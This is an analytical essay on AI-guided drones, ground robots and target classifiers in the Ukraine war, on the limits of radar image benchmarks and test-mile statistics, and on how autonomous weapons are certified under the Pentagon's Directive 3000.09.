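A higher hit rate also makes a pilot's mistakes more likely to kill. Suppose pilots choose a civilian vehicle on 2 of every 100 flights. They would strike an average of 0.3 civilian vehicles per 100 flights at a 15% hit rate, and 1.5 at 75%. An army that keeps flying as many drones would therefore hit five times as many civilian vehicles, while one that flies fewer drones to destroy the same number of targets would hit no more than before, because the proportion of successful strikes that are mistaken stays the same.

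In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. But in September 2026, McAuliffe wrote in *Lethal algorithms* that reliable numbers were unavailable and that AI-guided drones still seemed to be a small share of the total.

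### Software that picks the target

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target. Other software searches the camera image for objects it has learned to recognise, and can suggest one to the pilot or attack it. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR that detects and locks onto targets from 1 kilometre away. The objects it recognises include infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. CSIS found in early 2025 that systems in the war typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own, and that people still decided whether to attack.

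Later reports suggest there had already been an exception. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, which became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front in a "Terminator mode" with no link to a pilot. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones later searched the area, and the team concluded that the quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

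Nobody watched the attack, and the account of it comes mainly from the drones' manufacturer. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* notes that the drones sent no video and that the company has not repeated the trial. McAuliffe adds that the drones may have followed a pre-programmed plan, which would make it doubtful that they selected their targets. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

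The evidence about Russia comes mainly from wreckage. Ukrainian specialists who examined Russia's V2U drone found a computer running targeting software, and McAuliffe reports that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. Nobody could have steered or recalled those versions in flight. But the missing hardware does not show how they chose their targets, since someone could have loaded a picture of a particular building before launch.

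On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software chose the final target. Investigators think it had learned to recognise propane tanks. On its way, the drone failed to get around a building and crashed into a wall (Kramer, 2026). According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the investigators based their conclusion on the drone's Nvidia computer and its lack of antennas, among other evidence.

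Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls the drone fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls its autonomy partial because people picked the area. McAuliffe's description is better for assigning responsibility, because whoever sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city had already decided to put civilians in danger, and the software chose only where on the site to strike. The drone also failed to avoid a wall, which shows that navigation errors can kill bystanders even if the classification is correct.

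According to McAuliffe, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said since the 2024 test that a drone selected targets in Crimea without a link to its pilot, but that the drone was not in mass production. There is fairly good evidence that both armies have tried software that chooses targets, but little evidence that either uses it routinely. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

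In an intermediate design, a pilot guides the drone to an area, and software takes over the search if the link then fails. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary, warning that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. Careful planning can reduce the risk for a fixed target such as a refinery. CSIS describes an operator of the long-range Lyutyi drone who receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images and air defence positions. Such planning is less useful against a truck on a road, which may have left long before the drone arrives.

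### Supply runs and evacuations

Ground robots became much more common in Ukraine between 2025 and 2026. *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) counts 2,931 missions in November 2025. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports 31,398 in October 2026, most of them simple supply runs. Ukraine planned to field 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to the Greek news site Newsit. The robots typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, according to *Machines instead of people* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

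Part of the increase comes from more units reporting their missions. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* reports that the number of reporting units rose from 117 to 230 in five months. Over roughly the same period, January to May, the monthly total of missions rose from 7,511 to 14,059, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). The average reporting unit therefore carried out no more missions in May than in January, at about 60 a month. The counts are also skewed toward successful missions, because units earn points for each one and can spend them on equipment. They are good evidence that robots have become widespread, but they do not give a failure rate.

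Robots still account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). In May 2025, one carried a wounded soldier along a 12-kilometre route north of Kharkiv, according to Hubina's *Khartiia Brigade successfully evacuates wounded soldier thanks to ground robot* (2025). UNIAN quotes a platoon commander who says that the wounded do not always agree to be evacuated by robot, and that enemy fire can destroy three or four vehicles in a week.

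People drive nearly all of these robots remotely. No source gives an exact share. In late October 2026, a month in which the robots carried out more than 31,000 missions, a Ukrainian regiment called Lava announced what it described as the first autonomous supply mission in combat. According to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, another robot first drove the route and scanned it with lidar to make a 3D model. The supply robot then followed the model and used cameras to look for the road, its edges and obstacles. It drove 93% of the 20-kilometre route by itself, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UA.News and UNIAN describe the trip as free of human intervention, which contradicts the regiment's own figures.

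As with the US Army's leader-follower trucks, another vehicle has already driven the route, but here the second vehicle may follow hours or days later. A shell crater or a mine could appear in the meantime. The cameras may detect the crater but would probably miss a buried mine.

A battalion commander told LB.ua that the software helps where the link may drop or where an operator would struggle to drive fast. He wants one "dispatcher" to supervise several robots. One successful trip is weak evidence that this would be safe, especially since an operator still had to drive the robot part of the way. If the link had failed on that stretch, the robot would have had to stop or drive itself over ground where its operator had chosen not to rely on the software. Before departure, a unit should therefore identify where it expects to take over and check that the link works there.

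Remote driving is tiring too. The Lowy Institute cites a unit whose robot spent 88.5 hours on 18 trips in a month, almost five hours per trip. Software that drives the easy parts would give the operator time to watch for mines and enemy drones. It could also cause the same inattention that contributed to the Uber crash, though a supply robot on an empty track endangers far fewer bystanders than a car in a city.

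### Armed ground robots

Armed robots are much less common than supply robots, though they attract more attention. The manufacturer Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, says that only "a very small number" of them are used in combat (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, but no infantry. CSIS reports that people operated the robots remotely. In April 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had captured a position without infantry and that its Russian defenders had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cautions that unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous.

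A robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025. Kirichenko describes it as remote-controlled and says it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. A person therefore decided when to fire, although software can help aim such guns.

Controlling many armed robots at once is harder. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes Russian reports of an attack near Lyman in which 18 robots carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. The Russian side claimed to have destroyed all 28, but Ukraine has not confirmed the attack. Operators of such robots see the ground through a low camera and rely on a drone overhead to see the wider area. If jamming cuts only the drone's video, an operator may still be able to fire with little idea who is behind the next wall.

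*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Russia's Uran-9 as "deployed". Deployment is not evidence that an armed robot's link to its operators is dependable, and the listing does not show how often the Uran-9's operators lost contact with it.

When a robot that carries a gun loses its link to the operator, the simplest rule is to let it drive back along a known route with its weapon locked. Stopping is a poor response if the enemy can then capture the robot, and firing without an operator would be worse.

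### Turning combat video into training data

The war has produced an enormous amount of video for training target classifiers. CSIS describes how Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, began in 2022 by training models on footage from fixed cameras beside major roads, which showed Russian columns moving through the country. These models became much less useful when Russian forces retreated from the north and the front settled. The team had to start again with drone video, in which objects appear at different sizes and angles.

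Volunteers and private companies helped label the video. The team gave them common rules for things such as image resolution and season, and built what it calls a "universal military data set". It also keeps a separate set of images for testing, with tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Vetted developers can train their software on selected parts of the main collection inside a protected system, without seeing the sensitive material. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height.

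Foreign companies use data from the war too. CSIS reports that Quantum Systems, a drone maker with roots in Germany, plans to train its recognition software on Ukrainian datasets. InternetUA, citing DefenseScoop, reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has added more than 500,000 hours of labelled combat drone video to a library for defence contractors. Even at one image a second, that much video would yield 1.8 billion images, so people have probably not checked every label.

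Real footage is more valuable than staged images because it includes smoke, bad weather and an enemy who is trying to hide. Collecting it continually also lets developers respond to new camouflage, but even a large collection can have serious gaps.

### What the video leaves out

Few civilians remain where drones film most of the fighting, so the footage shows many military trucks and few school buses. If a classifier is trained and tested on such footage, the test will not measure how often it confuses the two. Avengers' pictures of hidden tanks help measure how many tanks a classifier misses, but a good estimate of false alarms also requires many pictures of tractors, ambulances and buses.

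The categories that CSIS lists for ZIR include infantry but not wounded or surrendering soldiers. If labellers mark every person in uniform as infantry, the software learns to treat a soldier with raised hands as a target. Developers could label surrender separately, but they would have few examples, and some soldiers might fake surrender once they knew that drones responded to it.

Video records leave out strikes that sent no video. Kokhanovskyy's drones sent none, and ordinary guided drones often lose their video when jamming is strongest. Suppose 100 guided drones attack. The video lasts until impact for 40 of them, and 36 of those hit. Jamming cuts the video from the other 60, of which 30 hit. The hit rate is 90% for the filmed attacks but 66% for all of them. Errors could also stay hidden, because nobody sees whom the other drones hit. An army can reduce this gap by sending a second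 drone to film a random sample of all strikes, including those in heavy jamming.

Allies who train software on this video would still need new tests before using it elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

### The seconds after lock-on

With terminal guidance, a pilot must make nearly all the important judgments before locking on: what the object is, whether it is a lawful target, and who is nearby. The pilot may have to make them from poor video. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a strike 20 kilometres away on "what appeared to be a Russian tank", which the pilot said would have been impossible without guidance. The guidance helped him hit the object but could not help him confirm that it was a tank.

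The Ukrainian company TAF Drones says its module can lock onto a stationary target from up to 500 metres away while the drone flies at up to 120 km/h, according to Kyiv Post. At that top speed, the drone would reach the target 15 seconds after locking on from 500 metres, or 30 seconds after locking on from 1 kilometre.

| What may change | In 15 seconds | In 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks towards the target at 5 km/h | 21 m | 42 m |
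| A person runs towards it at 15 km/h | 63 m | 125 m |
| The target drives towards a village at 50 km/h | 208 m | 417 m |

The crew could also climb out and surrender, or a passer-by could stop to help an injured person. Tracking software is designed to keep the object in view, so it does not respond to any of this unless someone has designed it to.

A pilot with a working link may be able to intervene, but has less time than the table suggests. If the drone locks on from 500 metres and a jammer covers the last 250 metres, the link fails 7.5 seconds after the lock. A delay of two to three seconds leaves the pilot about five seconds to notice the change and react, after which nobody can stop the attack.

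This gap is still much shorter than in Wood's case of an anti-tank weapon that searches for an hour. The pilot's earlier judgment can be enough for a tank in an open field, where the situation is unlikely to change in 15 seconds, but it often isn't enough for a van on a village street. Pilots should therefore lock on as late as the jamming allows, and hold fire where people could enter the blast area before the drone arrives.

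Designers could also have the drone break off its attack and fly to an empty spot the pilot chose beforehand if its target changes shape sharply or a new person appears beside it. This would waste some drones on false alarms, and an enemy could exploit the rule by standing dummies next to its tanks. The rule would make most sense near homes, where a mistaken strike would do more harm than the loss of a drone.

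The ground station can store the pilot's video up to the moment the link fails, along with the time of lock-on. Investigators could then determine what the pilot saw before committing the drone, and whether anything changed while the pilot could still turn it away.

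## What test data can prove: radar images and test miles

Combat video from Ukraine leaves out many of the strikes that went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate reliably. Planned tests can give a better estimate because the testers know the right answer for every image and the length of every drive. But a high score may not measure what an army needs to know, as happened with the best-known set of military radar images, and even a test with no errors may be too short to prove much.

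### Ten vehicles on grass

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of 14,557 radar images that the US military released in the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies on recognising targets in such images still rely on it.

The dataset covers ten vehicles: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four lighter armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a tracked howitzer (2S1), a tracked anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). An aircraft took radar images of them from all sides and at depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) of 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees.

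*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes the standard test. A network trains on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Networks have scored about 99% for several years, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The test conditions are very easy. Each vehicle sits in the centre of its image, the ground is flat grass, and the viewing angle differs by only two degrees between the training and test images. Most of the public images come from the same location.

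### Recognising the ground

Shaya blanked out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time.

Researchers have known about this problem for two decades. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher, Rosenbach and Schiller showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by exploiting clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle. The clutter was identical in the training and test images. The three researchers warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it scored over 40%.

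Belloni and colleagues tested a classifier on radar images with parts removed. Its accuracy fell from 98% on whole images to 33% without the ground clutter and 27% without the vehicle, so it seemed to rely on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle. Some of the drop may have occurred because the classifier had never seen images with parts removed. Shaya avoided most of this problem by masking the training images in the same way as the test images.

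In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter each contributed to a classifier's score for the right answer. They replaced these regions with noise in every combination and averaged the change that each region made, a measure called the Shapley value. Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total across eight networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter.

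Li and colleagues call this "non-causality" because the grass happens to appear with the T-72 in this collection but does not make a vehicle a T-72. The height, density and water content of the plants affect the radar echo, and the contrast between vehicle and ground varied from class to class in the same way in the training and test data. When Li and colleagues randomised that contrast, the networks relied less on background clutter, but the larger ones could still use its texture.

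The images do contain enough information to recognise the vehicles. Shaya's network scored 98.5% with everything outside a square around the vehicle blanked out. The square included a little ground, but Heiligers and Huizing got 97.2% using exact outlines. A score of 99% can therefore come from a network that recognises vehicles, one that partly recognises patches of grass, or a mixture. The standard test doesn't show which, because each vehicle appears on the same ground in the training and test images. An army would find out only when the network had to classify vehicles on different ground.

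### New scenes and new angles

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandy ground and bare soil. The vehicles are off-centre in the images, and trees or buildings partly hide some of them. Although the project took nearly two years, the team collected most of the data at night, in light wind and with no rain or snow.

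The table gives the best score that any of ten classifiers achieved in each of their tests. Guessing among 40 types would give 2.5%.

| What differed between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of the same collection) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar wave) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 43.1% |
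| Scene: trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% |

Even the 96.4% is probably too high. Shaya notes that images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random split puts such images in both the training and the test set.

Shaya then repeated the masking experiment on ATRNet-STAR.

| What the network could see | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
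|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |

The background helped the network in familiar scenes but misled it in new ones, where hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that training on the vehicle alone also worked better on MSTAR, but Shaya found no such gain on MSTAR. The benefit may depend on the network, but a gain is easier to explain when the scene changes.

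Pre-training on more radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya tested a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background slightly more than a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and it scored only 16.8% in new scenes.

The viewing angle affects accuracy nearly as much as the scene does. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya's accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

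Another experiment imitated an army that has images of most vehicles at the angle it needs, but lacks them for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised those few vehicles only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no images of any vehicle at that angle. It misidentified nearly 90% of their images as a vehicle it did have images of at that angle. This is partly because the network had to choose one of 40 names and could not answer "unknown". But an analyst who saw it name the other vehicles correctly would have little reason to doubt its answers.

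Shaya suggests that the software should compare the angle of each new image with the nearest training angle for every candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This is practical because a force usually knows where its radar was. This check doesn't help when the scene is unfamiliar, which is harder to measure.

### Wrong and 90% confident

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a similar failure in an experimental target classifier. The classifier did well at first, when its sensor viewed the ground at a slant and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When the Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy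 at 90%.

An operator who believed that estimate would expect 10 wrong labels in 100 but get 75. Simpson blamed the training data but still wanted the Air Force to pursue such software.

According to Defense One, the 25% accuracy came from a test with a different sensor and viewing angle, though Military Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions". Neither publication says how many images the Air Force used. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which change lowered the accuracy, but Shaya's results make the angle a plausible cause.

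### Where 275 million miles comes from

The tests discussed so far failed because they did not resemble later use. A test can also be too small, which is easiest to see with driverless cars, where the failures that matter most are rare.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the research institute RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Suppose the chance of a failure in any one mile is *F*, and that miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then

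(1 − *F*)ⁿ.

A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *F* is small, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, which leaves *nF* ≈ 3, or

*F* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% after a hundred trials and 0.3% after a thousand.

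American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting that rate into the formula gives *n* = 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. If the cars' death rate matched the human rate, measuring it to within 20%, instead of only showing that it lies below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

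Testing for more common failures takes far fewer miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so autonomous vehicles could show a lower rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### What driverless taxis have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly the RAND minimum.

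Those miles included at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after being struck by another car, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. This death counts even if the Waymo car was not at fault, because the human death rate also includes such cases. One death raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Even if there were no others, 271.3 million miles would show only that the rate is below about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and the human rate is lower than that. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* confirms that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

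The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to 3 crashes instead of about 58. That difference is far too large to be chance. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but an independent study checked an earlier part of its record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crash reports that federal rules require from driverless car companies with police records of human crashes. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the researchers' employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according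 to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix, but slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, so it supports Waymo's later figures but does not verify them.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. This objection matters more for a claim about driving software in general than for a pedestrian, who benefits from the braking whatever the reason for it.

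### Why no army can collect the same record

Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped, Quartz (2026) reports. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that it hardly ever snows there. The company can drive the same streets thousands of times because passengers pay for the trips. Its cars drove about 50 million more miles in three months.

The US Army's driverless supply trucks and other convoy vehicles drove a little over 3,000 miles at one exercise. Even if they had needed no human help, the 3/*n* rule would only put an upper limit of about one per 1,000 miles on the rate of interventions. A hundred trucks each driving 50 miles a day would take 150 years to reach 275 million miles. They could cover the 3.9 million miles for injuries in about two years, so an army could realistically gather that evidence on its own bases.

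Test miles would still provide little evidence of how safely the vehicles would drive in war. There are no police records of how often human drivers crash on tracks under shellfire, so there is no human crash rate to compare against. The terrain also differs in each new theatre. If engineers retrain the software in a day, as DARPA says its off-road teams now can, it is doubtful how many of the earlier miles are still evidence of the new version's safety. An army could accumulate miles in combat, but this would put people in the vehicles' path at risk.

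### Three thousand civilian vehicles for each condition

The same rule applies to a target classifier. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1 in 1,000 raises the share of alerts that are correct from 16% to about 91%. To show that the false-alarm rate is that low, testers need to run the classifier on about 3,000 images of civilian vehicles without a single false alarm.

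That result holds only for the conditions the images cover. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles make 60 combinations, and testing each with 3,000 images would require 180,000. Spreading 3,000 images over all 60 leaves 50 for each. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles in one combination of snow, terrain and viewing angle, 20 times the limit, it would still have a 36% chance of making no mistakes on the 50 images for that combination.

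In practice, a test needs more than 180,000 images, because even a very good classifier makes some errors. A classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would make about 18 errors in 180,000 images and fail a test that allows none. A sensible test allows a few errors and uses more images to make up for them.

| Errors allowed per condition | Images per condition | Images for 60 conditions | Chance that this very good classifier passes all 60 |
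|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 180,000 | Almost none |
| 1 | 4,750 | 285,000 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 378,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 630,000 | 96% |

All these figures assume that the images are independent. Thirty images each of 100 trucks make 3,000 images, but if the classifier gets either all or none of each truck's images right, the testers have only 100 independent cases and can rule out only error rates above 3%. Shaya counts 97,375 distinct images in the public release of ATRNet-STAR (the published total of 194,324 includes each one in two formats), but they show just 40 types of vehicle in five scenes. Consecutive frames of a drone video aren't independent either.

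An army could reduce the number of test images it needs by showing that some conditions make little or no difference. In Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, changing the frequency band mattered far less than changing the scene. Testers could then use most of their images to cover different scenes and angles. They would need evidence for each condition they tested less, because a condition that hardly affects one classifier may cause errors in another.

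### An enemy who looks for the failures

The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but an enemy looks for cases in which the software fails. If one camouflage pattern in 1,000 defeats a classifier, its miss rate in a random test will be about 0.1%. An enemy who discovers that pattern, perhaps by experimenting on a captured drone, can paint it on every tank and raise the miss rate to nearly 100%.

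This adaptation can also harm civilians. If soldiers begin to travel in ordinary vans, the other side may retrain its classifier to flag vans, and the false-alarm rate measured before the retraining no longer applies.

No number of random samples fixes this. An army can hire a separate team to search for failures as an enemy would, with access to the software and plenty of time. Such a team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, it can't calculate a failure rate, because a cleverer opponent may succeed. The 3/*n* rule is therefore most useful for conditions that nobody chooses in order to deceive, such as weather, and least useful for camouflage and decoys.

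### Simulated images

Defense One reports that researchers increasingly train military classifiers on artificial images because real images of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Software can produce 180,000 images overnight. But if a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 simulated images, the test puts an upper bound on its error rate only in simulation. Whether that bound holds for real images depends on how closely the simulated images match them.

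According to Liu and colleagues, simulated radar images still differ from real ones in their background clutter, the echoes from the vehicle and the speckle (the grain typical of radar images). Researchers often imitate a hidden vehicle by setting part of the image to zero, but a real tree beside a vehicle can add echoes of its own, which is a different problem for the classifier.

Simulated data can also have the same faults as the data it is based on. The SAMPLE dataset pairs simulated and real images of some MSTAR vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that SAMPLE may have the same background problem as MSTAR.

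Simulated images are more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none. A tester can change the ground under a simulated tank while keeping the tank the same. If the classifier's label changes, the classifier has failed, whatever its average score. To support a claim about real error rates, testers would first have to recreate a sample of real scenes in the simulator and check that the classifier makes the same mistakes on the real and simulated images. A simulator that passes this check for desert scenes may still be inaccurate for forest scenes.

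### Staged trials

A staged trial uses real sensors and real vehicles, so it avoids the simulator's errors. But it is expensive, so the samples are small. If 200 passes over a test range produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be 1.5%.

Organisers can learn more from those passes if they swap the positions of the tank and the tractor, then fly over again. This inexpensive step would show whether the system recognises the vehicle or the ground, which MSTAR's standard test cannot show. They should also bring many more civilian vehicles than a normal exercise includes.

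Developers should not know the test cases in advance. The survey of radar recognition points out that researchers all know MSTAR's test images and can tune their methods to them. It proposes a common set whose labels stay secret. In an army, an office outside the development programme could hold such a set and replace part of it after each use, because even a secret test loses value if developers can submit new versions until one passes.

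Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. A developer may train a weapon's software on many climates but repeatedly adjust it after trials in one part of Europe. The software then performs better there but worse in places where nobody has tried it. They also write that no binding standards govern how countries validate military AI, and that existing certification procedures, designed for conventional weapons, offer little guidance on measures specific to AI.

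### Monitoring and retesting

Monitoring after release provides evidence from real operating conditions. It works for driverless taxis because a federal order requires companies to report crashes, including minor contact. Six months of these reports list 797 crashes involving Waymo cars, according to Infobae. Yet David Harkey, president of the IIHS, considers the reporting system not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

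Armies have a harder task, because a wrong label is often less obvious than a crash. If a drone destroys a van that the software labeled a military truck, and no one inspects the wreck, the error may be recorded as a success. An army can limit this problem by having analysts label a random sample of images without seeing the software's answers, including images in which the software found nothing. It should also record every time an operator overrides the software. These records can reveal a sudden drop in accuracy, such as the one soldiers noticed in Maven when the weather changed, but some people may die before the trend becomes clear.

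After each update, engineers have to decide how much to test again. They can rerun all the cases that earlier versions got wrong, which is quick and catches old faults that have returned. They also need new images, because the developers may have trained the update on the old ones. If a force allows its software to change every day, it can't collect thousands of new samples per condition each time. It could use the daily versions only to suggest objects to analysts, and use a fully tested version that is updated less often for anything that steers a weapon.

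### Certifying a weapon instead of approving each attack

Since operators often accept wrong labels, an army might prefer to rely on certification. Independent testers would approve a weapon for certain conditions, and it could then attack in those conditions without a person approving each attack. Testers can take months where an operator may have seconds, repeat trials, and measure error rates that no operator could notice from personal experience. Certification would also force the army to collect evidence, which it can avoid if it puts a human in the loop and assumes that person will catch the errors.

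The reply is that a certificate describes performance over many cases, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 does not show whether the vehicle now in view is the exception. Testers also cannot know months in advance whether a crew will surrender or a family will be sheltering nearby, and the law requires someone to consider both. The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed by Military Times all said they leave the final decision to an operator because of the risk to civilians.

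This objection is decisive where civilians may be present and the facts can change. It is weaker for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where the main question is whether the object is a missile, though the Patriot shootdowns show that a system can misidentify even that. For driving software, militaries have to rely on certification in any case.

Certification also shifts some of the operator's work but doesn't remove it. Someone has to check on the day that the weather, ground and sensor match those in the certificate, and has to know how much testing supports each entry. If the testers used only 50 snow images, a commander who reads "no false alarms in snow" could still face a true rate of almost 6%.

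## The Pentagon directive and the United Nations draft rules

The United States already requires a form of certification for some autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials must approve such a weapon before the armed forces develop it and again before they use it. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

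Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's updated directive on autonomous weapons grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but set no major new limits on developing them. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also judged that the update made the policy clearer without changing much of substance.

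### Who selects the target

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. Its software may do almost everything else, including finding possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to the target.

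A "specific target group" means particular objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. An officer who sends a weapon against a column that a drone has just filmed has therefore selected the targets. But a weapon sent to find any T-72 within 20 kilometres selects its own targets, so it is autonomous.

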